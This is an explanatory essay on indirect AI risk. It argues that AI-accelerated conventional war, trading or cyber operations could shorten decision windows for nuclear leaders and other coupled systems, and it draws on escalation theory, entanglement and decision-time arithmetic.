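# How AI that speeds up war, trading or cyber operations can shorten decision time in systems it does not control

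## How speed in one domain can shorten decisions in another

Artificial intelligence (AI) can add to the risk of a catastrophe in a system that contains no AI. Armed forces, trading firms and hackers use it to act faster, and leaders who control nuclear weapons, bank supervisors, and the operators of power and water systems have to react to what they do. If events reach those people sooner or in greater numbers, they may have to decide with less time and worse information. No catastrophe has happened this way so far.

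*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software for intelligence and command. AI explains part of that pace, according to the Washington Post, as cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). It is hard to tell how much, because the target counts also reflect the aircraft and missiles used.

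Iran has no nuclear weapons, but suppose a war at the same pace broke out between two nuclear-armed states, and one side's satellites appeared to show missiles heading for its capital. Its leader would have minutes to judge whether the warning was real and what the missiles carried. Meanwhile, hundreds of conventional strikes would be landing, some perhaps on radars and command posts that the nuclear forces also use. Even if the satellites, launch crews and codes worked exactly as they did decades ago, the leader could have less time, or less information, than in a slower war.

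In this case, conventional war is the *accelerated domain*, the field in which AI speeds up action. The nuclear forces are the *coupled system*, which depends on the accelerated domain, shares parts with it or must react to it, but does not use that AI. *Indirect risk* is the chance of harm in a coupled system from AI used elsewhere. Under *tight coupling*, the connection between the two has so little slack that a disturbance in one reaches the other before anyone can step in.

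### The time budget

Some of the time before a deadline always goes on finding out what is happening and on carrying out whatever the decision turns out to be. The *decision window* is the remainder:

decision window = deadline − (warning + checking + execution)

The deadline is the moment an option disappears. Warning is the time until sensors report. Checking is the time it takes to work out what the report means and get it to the person in charge. Execution is the time an order needs to take effect.

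A long-range missile takes around 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. Most of the other figures here come from *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of presidential launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground radars can pick up the missile about 10 minutes after launch, and they provide an independent check because they rely on a different physical principle. Once the president gives an order, the Pentagon's command centre can send it out in 1 minute, and land-based missiles can fire 2 minutes after their crews receive it.

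30 − 10 − 3 = 17 minutes

That estimate of the window is generous, since a missile that has just left its silo may not be safe from the warheads about to land there. A 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019) allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude. Using seven minutes instead of three shortens the window to 13 minutes.

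Checking also involves more than radar. Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of the North American warning command, lists the other tasks: as Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, describes it, officers must connect the president to the system, verify his identity, and brief him on the attacker's intent, on his options and on what each would cause. Some of this can overlap with the radar's work, but not all of it. Most published estimates accordingly come out lower than 13 minutes:

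- less than 10 minutes, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to unnamed analysts and Knight-Boyle repeats;
- at most 12 minutes, in an issue brief from NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative;
- "at best 2-3 minutes", according to Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. Other estimates differ, but they all start from about the same missile flight time, so the differences must come mostly from how many minutes each estimate allows for the steps before and after the decision.

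The thirty-minute deadline is partly a matter of policy. It applies only to a government that wants to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, a posture known as *launch on warning*. Submarines at sea may well survive an attack, so a president willing to retaliate with them could wait. Officials in the Carter administration made this objection, conceding in one critique that a president could decide in a few minutes but arguing that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

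Geography also affects decision time. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated that in most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might have it only 10 to 17 minutes before, because American submarines can operate close to its territory. Soviet planners are believed to have dealt with this by assuming that an attack would come only in a crisis, after they had raised the readiness of their forces. Podvig argues that Russian practice in peacetime therefore leans strongly against launching on warning. The forces have changed since 2006, but this reasoning matters for indirect risk because a conventional war is the kind of crisis in which that peacetime caution would lapse.

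### What speed elsewhere does to the budget

Faster conventional targeting can reduce a decision-maker's time by minutes in three ways, even though it does not make a ballistic missile fly any faster.

It can bring the deadline forward. A government that watches AI help its opponent find and destroy mobile launchers, radars and command posts may fear for its *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and conclude that it must act before that ability is gone. This deadline may run to hours or days where a missile's runs to minutes, but the arithmetic is the same, and it is unforgiving. The steps around the decision do not shrink along with the deadline, so the window closes faster than the deadline approaches. Cut the flight time in the worked example from 30 minutes to 15, roughly what the Congressional Research Service gives for missiles from submarines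 near the coast, keep the other entries at 13, and 17 minutes become 2. Half the deadline has gone, and almost nine-tenths of the window. (Radars may see a closer launch sooner, so the real loss could be smaller.)

Speed in one domain can also slow the checking of warnings in another, which leaves less time to decide. A fast war produces more launches, and warning systems cannot tell whether a missile that can carry either kind of warhead has a nuclear one on board. Cortino and Murphy (2026) warn in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that an opponent's AI could disrupt sensor data or orders, causing confusion and slower reactions. Even in peacetime, correcting an error can take longer than a missile needs to arrive. In 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents a false missile alert and needed 38 minutes to retract it by text message. The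 military had detected nothing, and no nuclear decision depended on the mistake. Knight-Boyle worries about how officials would have interpreted such an alert during a conflict with a nuclear-armed opponent, when a cyberattack on the warning system could plausibly have explained why the sensors showed nothing.

The remaining possibility is that people may feel rushed and use less time than they have, even though no entry in the budget changes. A leader with 13 minutes can decide in 4, particularly after a week of approving strikes at a pace that software made possible. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a related danger in *decision-support systems*, software that sorts information, predicts events or recommends actions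 for a human who decides. Opaque recommendations from such software can make a commander more inclined to act, and time pressure makes the recommendations harder to question. This effect is the hardest of the three to observe because the coupled system's equipment and timetable do not change.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) divides a nuclear decision into assessing the situation, developing and comparing options, and directing the forces. With less time, a president learns less about the situation, weighs fewer options and consults fewer advisers and allies. Winnefeld distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether a warning is real and whether the president launches at once. Holding fire on a false warning is a close call, and answering a real attack is what the system is meant to do. Launching on a false warning and failing to respond to a real one are both disasters, and Winnefeld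 thinks time pressure makes both more likely.

The Congressional Research Service also reports the opposing view that short deadlines are not so dangerous, because a president can always wait for more information and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. That is a fair description of calm periods, but Podvig responds that relations between states can worsen quickly, and that a severe enough accident could itself change the context. The disagreement is largely about what leaders would believe when a warning arrives, and a war already under way would change those beliefs.

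### Where indirect risk belongs among the risks from AI

SIPRI identifies three places where military AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. The first is *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. The second is the vehicles that deliver the weapons, such as Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself. The third is non-nuclear military uses of AI, where the risk is indirect. Promises to keep a human in charge of nuclear launches do not address this indirect risk, because a human may be in charge throughout and still have too little time to decide.

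*Entanglement* often links non-nuclear uses of AI to nuclear forces. It means that nuclear and conventional missions share satellites, radars, communications, bases or missiles. American early-warning satellites, one of SIPRI's examples, watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks. Finance and cyber operations have their own couplings. A bank supervisor has to act before a failing bank runs out of cash, and a power grid operator has to isolate a network before an intruder reaches the controls. Both need time to find out what is happening before they can act.

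A shortened nuclear decision can lead to escalation of different kinds, which SIPRI separates by what the state intended:

- *Deliberate escalation* is escalation that a state means to bring about, for instance by striking first because it expects to lose its forces.
- *Inadvertent escalation* follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect it to cross the other side's threshold. Bombing a radar in order to blind air defences, when the opponent also needs that radar to detect nuclear attack, could have this effect.
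- *Accidental escalation* comes from a mistake, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. A launch on a false warning is the plainest case.

Better sensors may prevent a launch based on a false warning, but they do not restrain a government that has read the situation correctly and believes it will lose its deterrent if it waits.

Many discussions of AI divide its dangers into misuse, where somebody does harm on purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. For indirect risks, which fit neither category, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a *structural* perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people choose. They use the example of the European railways in 1914, which worked as designed and were not misused. On one prominent but still disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments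 into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring about a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. If AI makes a state's deterrent look vulnerable, the state may feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system is involved in the escalation.

Structural risk is a broad category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy in it, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on their idea, acknowledges that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Indirect risk is narrower because it requires two identifiable systems and a connection between them that an investigator can look for.

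Indirect risk also differs from harm that merely falls on outsiders. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates first-order effects of AI from second-order effects, which are unintended consequences of the first. Pollution from a data centre harms third parties, yet it is a first-order effect. A nuclear crisis that grows out of an AI-assisted air campaign is second-order, because the crisis can speed up only after the campaign does. The paper also classes geopolitical risk as second-order, but there the term refers to tension caused by states racing to develop AI, whereas indirect risk comes from using AI.

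### Three links that evidence has to establish

An argument for indirect risk contains three claims: AI made a domain faster, the speed spread to a coupled system, and decisions there got worse as a result. Each claim can be true without the next one being true. In Iran, there is good evidence that strikes came quickly and that AI contributed. Former officials told O'Connor that the humans behind the software may be unable to keep up with it, but those humans were fighting the accelerated war, so their difficulties are weak evidence about anyone in charge of a nuclear arsenal. Similarly, a faster market may not affect bank supervisors if an automatic trading halt gives everyone time to assess the situation. Even if decisions in a coupled system do speed up, they may not get worse. To show that they did, a researcher has to find more errors of the kind Winnefeld describes, or choices that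 people would have made differently with the time they lost.

Theory is strongest on the middle claim. It can explain why a commander's speed would alarm an opponent's nuclear planners, and under which conditions it would not, but it cannot predict how often either happens. Mathematical models can estimate how much a small delay grows as it passes between systems, or how much the chance of a mistaken launch changes when the decision window shrinks, but the estimates are only as good as their inputs. Those inputs are poor for nuclear alarms. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled mistaken launches and found little public data on how often warnings had reached each level of review in the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia.

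Only records of real events can in principle support all three claims at once, because they describe actual leaders, traders and operators under real pressure. But these records are few and often secret, and they make it hard to separate the effect of speed from other causes. The Cold War's false alarms came before modern military AI, so they are evidence of how people behave when they have only minutes to decide, but not that AI shortened that time. Experiments can vary the time limit while holding other conditions constant, so they are the best test of whether haste by itself worsens decisions, though participants know the danger is not real.

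## Escalation theory: how a faster conventional war could hasten nuclear decisions

Strategists worried about haste in nuclear crises long before armies had AI. Their theories are mainly relevant to whether a faster conventional war would also speed up nuclear decisions. Nuclear-armed states have seldom fought each other, and never with nuclear weapons, so there are few cases to test the theories against.

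### From a burglar on the stairs to a shared satellite

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments could stumble into war because each feared that the other was about to attack out of the same fear. He began with a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling later made the paper a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

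In one of Schelling's models, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it surprises the other, −0.5 if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack together. Peace is therefore the best result for both. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking anyway, for example through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 0.2 for both sides, neither chooses to attack. If it is 0.8 for one side and 0.2 for the other, the side with the 0.2 chance does better by striking first. Its opponent can work this out, so both attack.

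In Schelling's model, the chance of war stays at its starting level until one side's basic chance of attacking passes a tipping point (0.5 with these payoffs), and then war is certain. Schelling was looking for a "multiplier", a process in which each side's fear feeds the other's and gradually raises the odds of war, but he did not find one. If real crises resemble this model, several fast wars could pass without nuclear consequences while the distance to the tipping point shrank unnoticed.

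Schelling also considered surprise attacks that can fail. If surprise works only half the time for either side, his formula moves the tipping point from 0.5 to 0.75, and both sides are safer. He concluded that a government may do well to improve its opponent's warning system at its own expense. AI that makes surprise more likely to succeed would have the opposite effect, endangering both sides, including the one that owns it.

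Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) describes conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to all-out "spasm" war. A large conventional war is on rung 12, and the first local nuclear attack meant to set an example is on rung 21. In Kahn's account, leaders mostly escalate on purpose, to show resolve, and they can stop, bargain or de-escalate on any rung. To do that, they need to agree roughly on which rung they are on, and they need pauses, which are fewer in a very fast war.

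In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen examined a hypothetical war between NATO and the Soviet Union and argued that conventional operations could wear down Soviet nuclear forces and lead to escalation that neither side intended. NATO aircraft attacking air defences would also damage radars that warned of nuclear attack, and navies hunting submarines in northern waters would encounter those that carried ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders might mistake the campaign for the start of an attempt to disarm them. Posen traced the danger to militaries' preference for offensive operations, the fog of war, and the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to defend itself look threatening to the other.

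James Johnson's *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* (2022) argues that AI could aggravate all of Posen's causes of inadvertent escalation. Johnson puts more weight on what leaders believe about the technology, and on the false information surrounding a digital-age crisis, than on what the weapons can do.

### The pre-emption threshold

A government that thinks an attack may be coming can strike first or wait. Suppose that striking first costs it L1, the damage from whatever the opponent still manages to fire back, and that being struck first costs it L2. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. If the leader puts the chance of an attack at p, waiting costs p × L2 on average, and striking first looks better when

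p × L2 > L1, which means p > L1 / L2

Let L1 be 80 and L2 be 100. The threshold is then 0.8, so a leader would have to be at least 80 per cent sure of an attack before striking. Now suppose the government comes to believe that an opponent's first strike would destroy most of the government's own retaliatory forces, which raises L2 to 160. The threshold falls to 0.5. A leader who is 60 per cent sure waits in the first case and strikes in the second, on the same evidence. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure these losses.

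The rule is a special case of a more general one in Schelling, which depends on the loss from mistakenly attacking and the loss from mistakenly waiting. In the second case above, the leader loses 80 by attacking a harmless opponent and an extra 80 by waiting when the opponent is hostile, so the leader attacks if the opponent is more likely than not to be hostile.

Forces that can survive a first strike keep L1 close to L2. If the opponent's submarines would survive, striking first brings terrible retaliation, so L1 is high. If a government's own submarines would survive, it can still retaliate after being struck first, so L2 is not much higher than L1. L1/L2 then approaches 1, and a government would have to be nearly certain of an attack to justify striking first.

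The formula assumes that a government loses nothing if nuclear war is avoided, which is not true of one that is losing a conventional war. If that defeat would bring a loss of C and a nuclear strike would avert it, the threshold becomes (L1 − C) / (L2 − C).

| Position of the government | L1 | L2 | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its nuclear forces look secure | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Its nuclear forces look vulnerable | 80 | 160 | 0 | 0.50 |
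| They look vulnerable and it is losing a conventional war | 80 | 160 | 40 | 0.33 |

If C were as large as L1, the government would have a reason to strike even if it did not fear an attack. The formula leaves out a great deal, including moral restraint, the hope of a ceasefire and the option of waiting longer to learn more. But it helps show how a faster war could affect a nuclear decision, by raising the feared chance of attack, raising the expected loss from waiting, or removing the time in which a leader might have discovered that the fear was groundless.

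### Fear of losing quickly

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the route to nuclear escalation most directly tied to speed. Machines react faster than people, so an army that relies on them can gain an edge in single engagements, and many such gains can add up to a faster campaign. The opposing headquarters then makes decisions about positions that have already changed. Some Chinese scholars call the extreme case, in which the action outruns human decision-making altogether, a "battlefield singularity". The slower army might lose without seeing defeat coming. Leaders who know this can happen have a reason to act early, and if they believe their regime or their nuclear command is in danger, that could mean threatening to use nuclear weapons or using them.

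A government that faces conventional defeat sooner than it expected could deliberately escalate to nuclear use earlier, without misreading any warning. There is some support for this in doctrine. The Eisenhower administration planned to use nuclear weapons to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies, and Horowitz and colleagues point to signs that Russia and Pakistan might use a few nuclear weapons to end a conventional war they were losing. They also quote Russian strategists who expected robotic systems to produce results "comparable to the battlefield efficiency of nuclear weapons".

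The weak step in this argument is the assumption that fast fighting leads to fast defeat. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary by the strategist Peter Singer, mentions a military analysis that called the Iran war a "90-second war" because each side had to find and strike targets so quickly. The war still went on for months. Rapid targeting did not produce the sudden collapse that this route requires, although Iran is a large country and one war cannot settle the matter. Horowitz and colleagues also allow that AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak armies, because much of the technology is commercial and spreads easily. A weaker state that could defend itself with cheap drones would have less need to threaten nuclear use.

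### Strikes on shared satellites, radars and command links

Commanders in a conventional war have good reasons to attack the satellites, radars and communications that guide their opponent's ordinary weapons. Under entanglement, the same attack weakens the opponent's nuclear forces, whatever its author intended. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argued that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach such equipment even in space or far from the fighting. He described three ways in which the victim might then escalate:

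- *Crisis instability.* The victim fears for its ability to retaliate and considers using its nuclear weapons before it loses them. In the terms of the threshold, L2 has gone up.
- *Misinterpreted warning.* The victim takes a conventional strike on its early-warning satellites for the preparation of a nuclear attack. Here p has gone up, and it can go up even if the victim's own missiles are safe.
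- *The damage-limitation window.* The victim thinks that the war may turn nuclear and wants to be able to destroy some of the opponent's missiles or intercept them. As it loses the sensors for that job, it is tempted to act while it still can, because L1 will be higher later.

Acton's main example is the American early-warning network, which also serves conventional missile defence, so Russia or China would have a motive to strike it in a conventional war. Acton has also examined missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. A force hunting conventional launchers may be unable to tell them from nuclear ones, and so may destroy part of a nuclear arsenal by mistake.

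Faster targeting could make these mistakes more likely. Planners who approve a thousand targets for a single day, as in Iran, have little time to check whether each one also serves a nuclear purpose. Horowitz and colleagues worry that weapons that choose their own targets could strike a regional command post linked to the strategic network, and that cyber software could accidentally enter a nuclear system. The timing of losses may also affect the victim's judgment, since a government that loses three radars in an hour has more reason to suspect a coordinated plan to blind it than one that loses them over three weeks.

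In *Entanglement*, a Carnegie Endowment report on Russian and Chinese views, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warned that even a local conventional war could escalate rapidly and unintentionally into a global nuclear one. They blamed officials' neglect of this danger, in Russia and elsewhere, on a deeply rooted belief that escalation would be deliberate. A government that holds this belief is poorly prepared for accidents on its own side and will be quick to interpret the other side's accidents as intentional.

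Entanglement results from choices that states made about their satellites, missiles and command systems, not from AI. Planners could use software to keep shared equipment off their target lists if they knew which equipment was shared. Strikes on such equipment do not automatically lead to escalation, since Ukraine has hit Russian bombers and early-warning radars without drawing a nuclear reply. Speed makes an existing hazard somewhat worse, but nobody has found a way to measure by how much.

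### Hunting launchers and submarines

Mobile missile launchers and submarines protect a nuclear arsenal because an attacker cannot find all of them at once. *Counterforce*, an attack on an opponent's military forces, especially its nuclear ones, would become more tempting if AI could sort through satellite images, drone video and sonar quickly enough to track the launchers and submarines. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better accuracy and surveillance were already making nuclear arsenals more vulnerable, and they expected robotics and AI to push the trend further.

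Horowitz and colleagues doubted that a disarming strike would work. Lieber and Press assumed that satellites would pass over roads every 24 minutes, and that both the satellites and long-range drones would be working. In a war that began as a conventional one, the other side would already be jamming, deceiving or destroying them. Submarines are even harder to target. The hunter has to detect an object, establish that it is a missile submarine, fix its position, track it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Small sea drones have short-range sensors and limited endurance, and messages travel slowly and not very far under water. A disarming strike would have to succeed against every boat at nearly the same moment. A single surviving warhead could destroy a city, and even a low probability of that may be enough to deter an attack.

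That assessment dates from 2019, and AI has improved greatly since then. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that AI, combined with hacked phones, computer vision and sensors in space, now makes it possible to track submarines, many missiles and other moving targets that nobody could track reliably until recently. He compares this to an insurance company using a phone app to learn how a customer drives after an hour in the pub. A military that has learned how a launcher usually moves has less need to watch it continuously.

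The Iran war offers some ambiguous evidence. Singer describes a lasting phase of the war in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones could find and destroy them. The Americans could clearly find many launchers, but a nuclear first strike would require finding all of them at once, which they could not do.

Leaders may react to the prospect of vulnerability long before they are actually vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues expect that a government worried about losing its deterrent might raise its alert level, give field commanders authority to launch, automate part of the launch process or adopt a doctrine of striking first. These steps would make sense to that government, but each would leave less time to catch a mistake in a later alarm unrelated to AI.

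### Too many events for a few people

In most nuclear-armed states, the people who would decide on nuclear use would also be running the conventional war. A head of government, a defence minister and a few officers approve sensitive strikes, talk to allies, deal with the press and receive warnings. If AI multiplies the events that reach them, each event gets less attention, and a backlog can grow abruptly, as the queueing models in the next section show. Schelling thought that even a calm and responsible government decides imperfectly in a crisis, because a hurried decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies happen to be finished.

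Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them. They imagine a case in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and an official who is uncertain and already worried takes the movement for possible preparations to fire. The movement could as easily be a precaution by a government that fears for its launchers, as the previous route would lead one to expect in a fast war.

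Machines also make errors, or help people make them. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses a CNN report that, during the Iran war, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the intelligence, which was entirely false. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, and one of CNN's sources thought the episode had almost started a war. The incident shows that a war against a state without nuclear weapons can lead to a confrontation with one that has them. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the report does not explain how the analyst used the AI, and somebody caught the mistake in time.

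### Flash wars and the missile clock

A *flash war* is a rapid, unintended escalation between automated systems that react to each other before people can step in. The name comes from the *flash crash*, a steep fall in market prices that happens and largely reverses within minutes. The obvious objection to applying the idea to nuclear war is that missile flight times have not shortened.

A reader put this objection well in an online discussion of *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022), a report for philanthropic donors. The reader argued that the effect of automation depends on what limits the pace of a fight. Where human decisions are the limit, as in cyber operations, short-range combat or propaganda, automation can speed everything up, and flash wars are plausible. In a nuclear exchange, the limit is the weapon's flight time. A government will have some time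 after a warning and gains little by responding sooner than it must. In past false alarms, officers waited for a second sensor to confirm the first. On this view, AI in warning systems is mostly welcome, because more and better sensors expose false alarms earlier.

Ruhl accepted most of this, including the physical limits on the speed of war, but replied that flash wars can make slower wars more likely. Two automated cyber systems might escalate against each other in seconds, and one might accidentally intrude on part of a nuclear command network. The victim could mistake the intrusion for preparation for a first strike. The rest of the crisis would unfold at human speed, but from a more dangerous starting point.

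The reader and Ruhl disagree less than it might seem. The reader is right that AI does not shorten a missile's flight, and Ruhl is right that flight time is only one of the deadlines a leader may face. They still disagree about how often a very fast incident would affect nuclear systems, and about whether the victim would use the minutes or hours that followed to find out what had happened.

Singer objects on different grounds and says that the time available to respond to a missile attack is itself shrinking. Hypersonic glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27 use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them late even though they do not fly much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. He puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and he thinks hypersonic weapons cut it to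 under ten. The upper end of his range is closer to a missile's whole flight time than to the time leaders have to decide. Satellites should also still see the rocket that launches a glider, so the defender mainly loses early radar confirmation and knowledge of where the weapon is going. That loss is real, but it comes directly from AI in the weapon and would exist without a faster conventional war.

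### Can leaders simply rely on their arsenals and wait?

Another criticism rests on the size of modern arsenals. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016) that the United States should not try to keep the ability to destroy most of China's long-range nuclear forces, because China could do a great deal to protect them, the political gains would be small, and the attempt would make escalation in a crisis more likely. If even the United States cannot expect to disarm China, then better targeting software does little to threaten Russia's larger arsenal. Russia's leaders then have no good reason to panic, and L1 stays close to L2 in the formula.

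This is a strong reply to the fear of a disarming strike between the largest nuclear powers. It is much less useful against Acton's misinterpreted warning, where the victim's missiles may be safe and the danger comes from what the victim thinks the attacker is about to do. Missiles that survive in their silos also do not deter much if their government expects to lose the links through which it would command them. The argument applies with less force, if at all, to the small arsenals of North Korea and Pakistan.

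Leaders have also shown that they can wait. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began because one side expected an imminent attack, which were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Governments that fear an attack usually do something other than attack first, partly because of the political cost of being the aggressor. Their reluctance ought to be even greater with nuclear weapons. Singer notes that several of the most dangerous ideas of the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first days and that the Americans then discarded them. This supports waiting, but waiting helped because the government had days to reconsider its first ideas.

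Leaders do not always want a crisis to be safe. Schelling described brinkmanship as walking down a curved slope that gets steeper, where nobody knows exactly how likely a slip is. A government goes a little way down on purpose so that its opponent will back off from the shared danger. In his example, a government exposes both sides to a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week the opponent refuses to comply, which adds up to about 10 per cent over ten weeks.

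If a faster war has three times as many dangerous incidents a week, and the weekly risk rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the total risk over ten weeks is about 26 per cent. But if the faster war ends in a third of the time, the total falls back to about 10 per cent. Speed therefore makes brinkmanship more dangerous only if the war lasts as long as a slow one would have, or if leaders handle each incident worse because the next has already begun. The Iran war, with its fast strikes and months of fighting, looks like the first case.

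### When AI buys time

AI can also lengthen the decision window, which is the most important counterargument, and Horowitz and colleagues give it nearly as much room as the danger. Modern sensors produce more data than human operators can handle, and software that sorts it could show leaders what an opponent's forces are really doing. Leaders who can see that no surprise attack is under way have less reason to fear the worst, and a government that knows its opponent would see an attack coming has less to gain from trying one. Automated management of communications could also keep command links working under attack, so that leaders do not have to act early for fear of losing contact with their forces. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) similarly argues that AI could improve the processing, verification and presentation of information about possible launches in American early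 warning.

These uses reduce the part of the time budget spent on checking, and nothing in escalation theory contradicts this. The doubts are whether the time saved would come where it is needed and whether it would be enough.

A surveillance network that lets one government see that its opponent's launchers are quiet also lets it see where they are. The watching government feels safer, but its opponent may feel that its deterrent is exposed. Horowitz and colleagues, referring to Schelling, add that some kinds of automation help when one side adopts them but do harm when both do. A government gains time to think if it alone can react faster, but neither side gains time if both react at machine speed.

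Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon, which is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also report that the United States used AI for planning and intelligence in Iran. Caution about putting AI into nuclear systems is sensible, but one side effect is that the uses that speed up conventional war arrive before those that could give nuclear decision-makers more time.

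Better information may not lead to better choices. Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans, all given explicit casualty figures, considered whether to continue a winnable ground war with Iran or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million. Among people who saw both nuclear options together, only 5.1 per cent chose the larger strike, but support for using a nuclear weapon of some kind rose to 40 per cent. The respondents were members of the public, not presidents, and the experiment did not vary the time available. Still, it suggests that accurate numbers, delivered quickly, will not by themselves make leaders give the deaths their proper weight.

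### Why posture matters

How much of this pressure reaches a nuclear decision depends on a state's existing rules and forces. Launch on warning shortens the time most, because it leaves only minutes to settle any doubt that a conventional war has raised. The United States and Russia both keep this option, and the Pentagon reports that China is moving towards it. Britain relies on submarines and in peacetime keeps its missiles at several days' notice to fire, so a burst of ambiguous events would put little pressure on it to decide quickly.

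China and India have both promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If a rival believed the promise, it would put p close to zero in a conventional war. But the promise cannot be verified, and a conventional campaign could strain it. If non-nuclear missiles were destroying China's nuclear launchers or cutting its command links, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the nuclear war had in effect begun. Caitlin Talmadge, in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), argued that a conventional war with the United States could threaten China's retaliatory forces enough to make its leaders reconsider their restraint. Pakistan has made no such promise. It relies on the threat of early nuclear use to deter a larger Indian army, so of the four routes, the fear of a quick defeat applies to it most directly.

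A larger arsenal is harder to disarm, and the difficulty grows faster than the arsenal. In Schelling's example, a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter it, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave only 100 missiles, the attacker needs 200 shots against an arsenal of 200, 800 against 400 (two per missile), and 2,400 against 800 (three per missile). Better targeting weakens this protection. If AI raised the chance of a hit from one half to three quarters, the attacker could reduce 400 missiles to 100 with 400 shots instead of 800.

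A small arsenal is the most exposed to improvements in an opponent's software. By Singer's count, China has about 600 warheads and the American stockpile has roughly 3,700. China is building more, which makes a disarming strike harder, though its rivals may build in reply. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with tactical weapons for regional wars. More tactical weapons would leave fewer steps between a lost conventional battle and a nuclear reply, even if they did not affect the safety of the missiles held in reserve.

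Posture can also change during a war without outsiders seeing it. A government may secretly send its launchers out of their garrisons, hand launch codes to field commanders or turn on an automated response, since announcing these steps could invite the attack it fears. Its opponent would go on planning fast conventional strikes, assuming that the peacetime rules still applied.

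## Mathematical models of coupled systems and of false alarms

Escalation theory gives reasons why a fast war might hurry a nuclear decision, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be. The simplest mathematical models that might provide an estimate cover failures that spread between systems, delays that build up when a decision-maker is busy, and false alarms that nobody explains in time. Larger models estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war.

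### Complex interaction and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents however well people run them. He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, a control panel light led the operators to think the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed it. Perrow blamed the combination of tight coupling and *complex interaction*, in which parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see.

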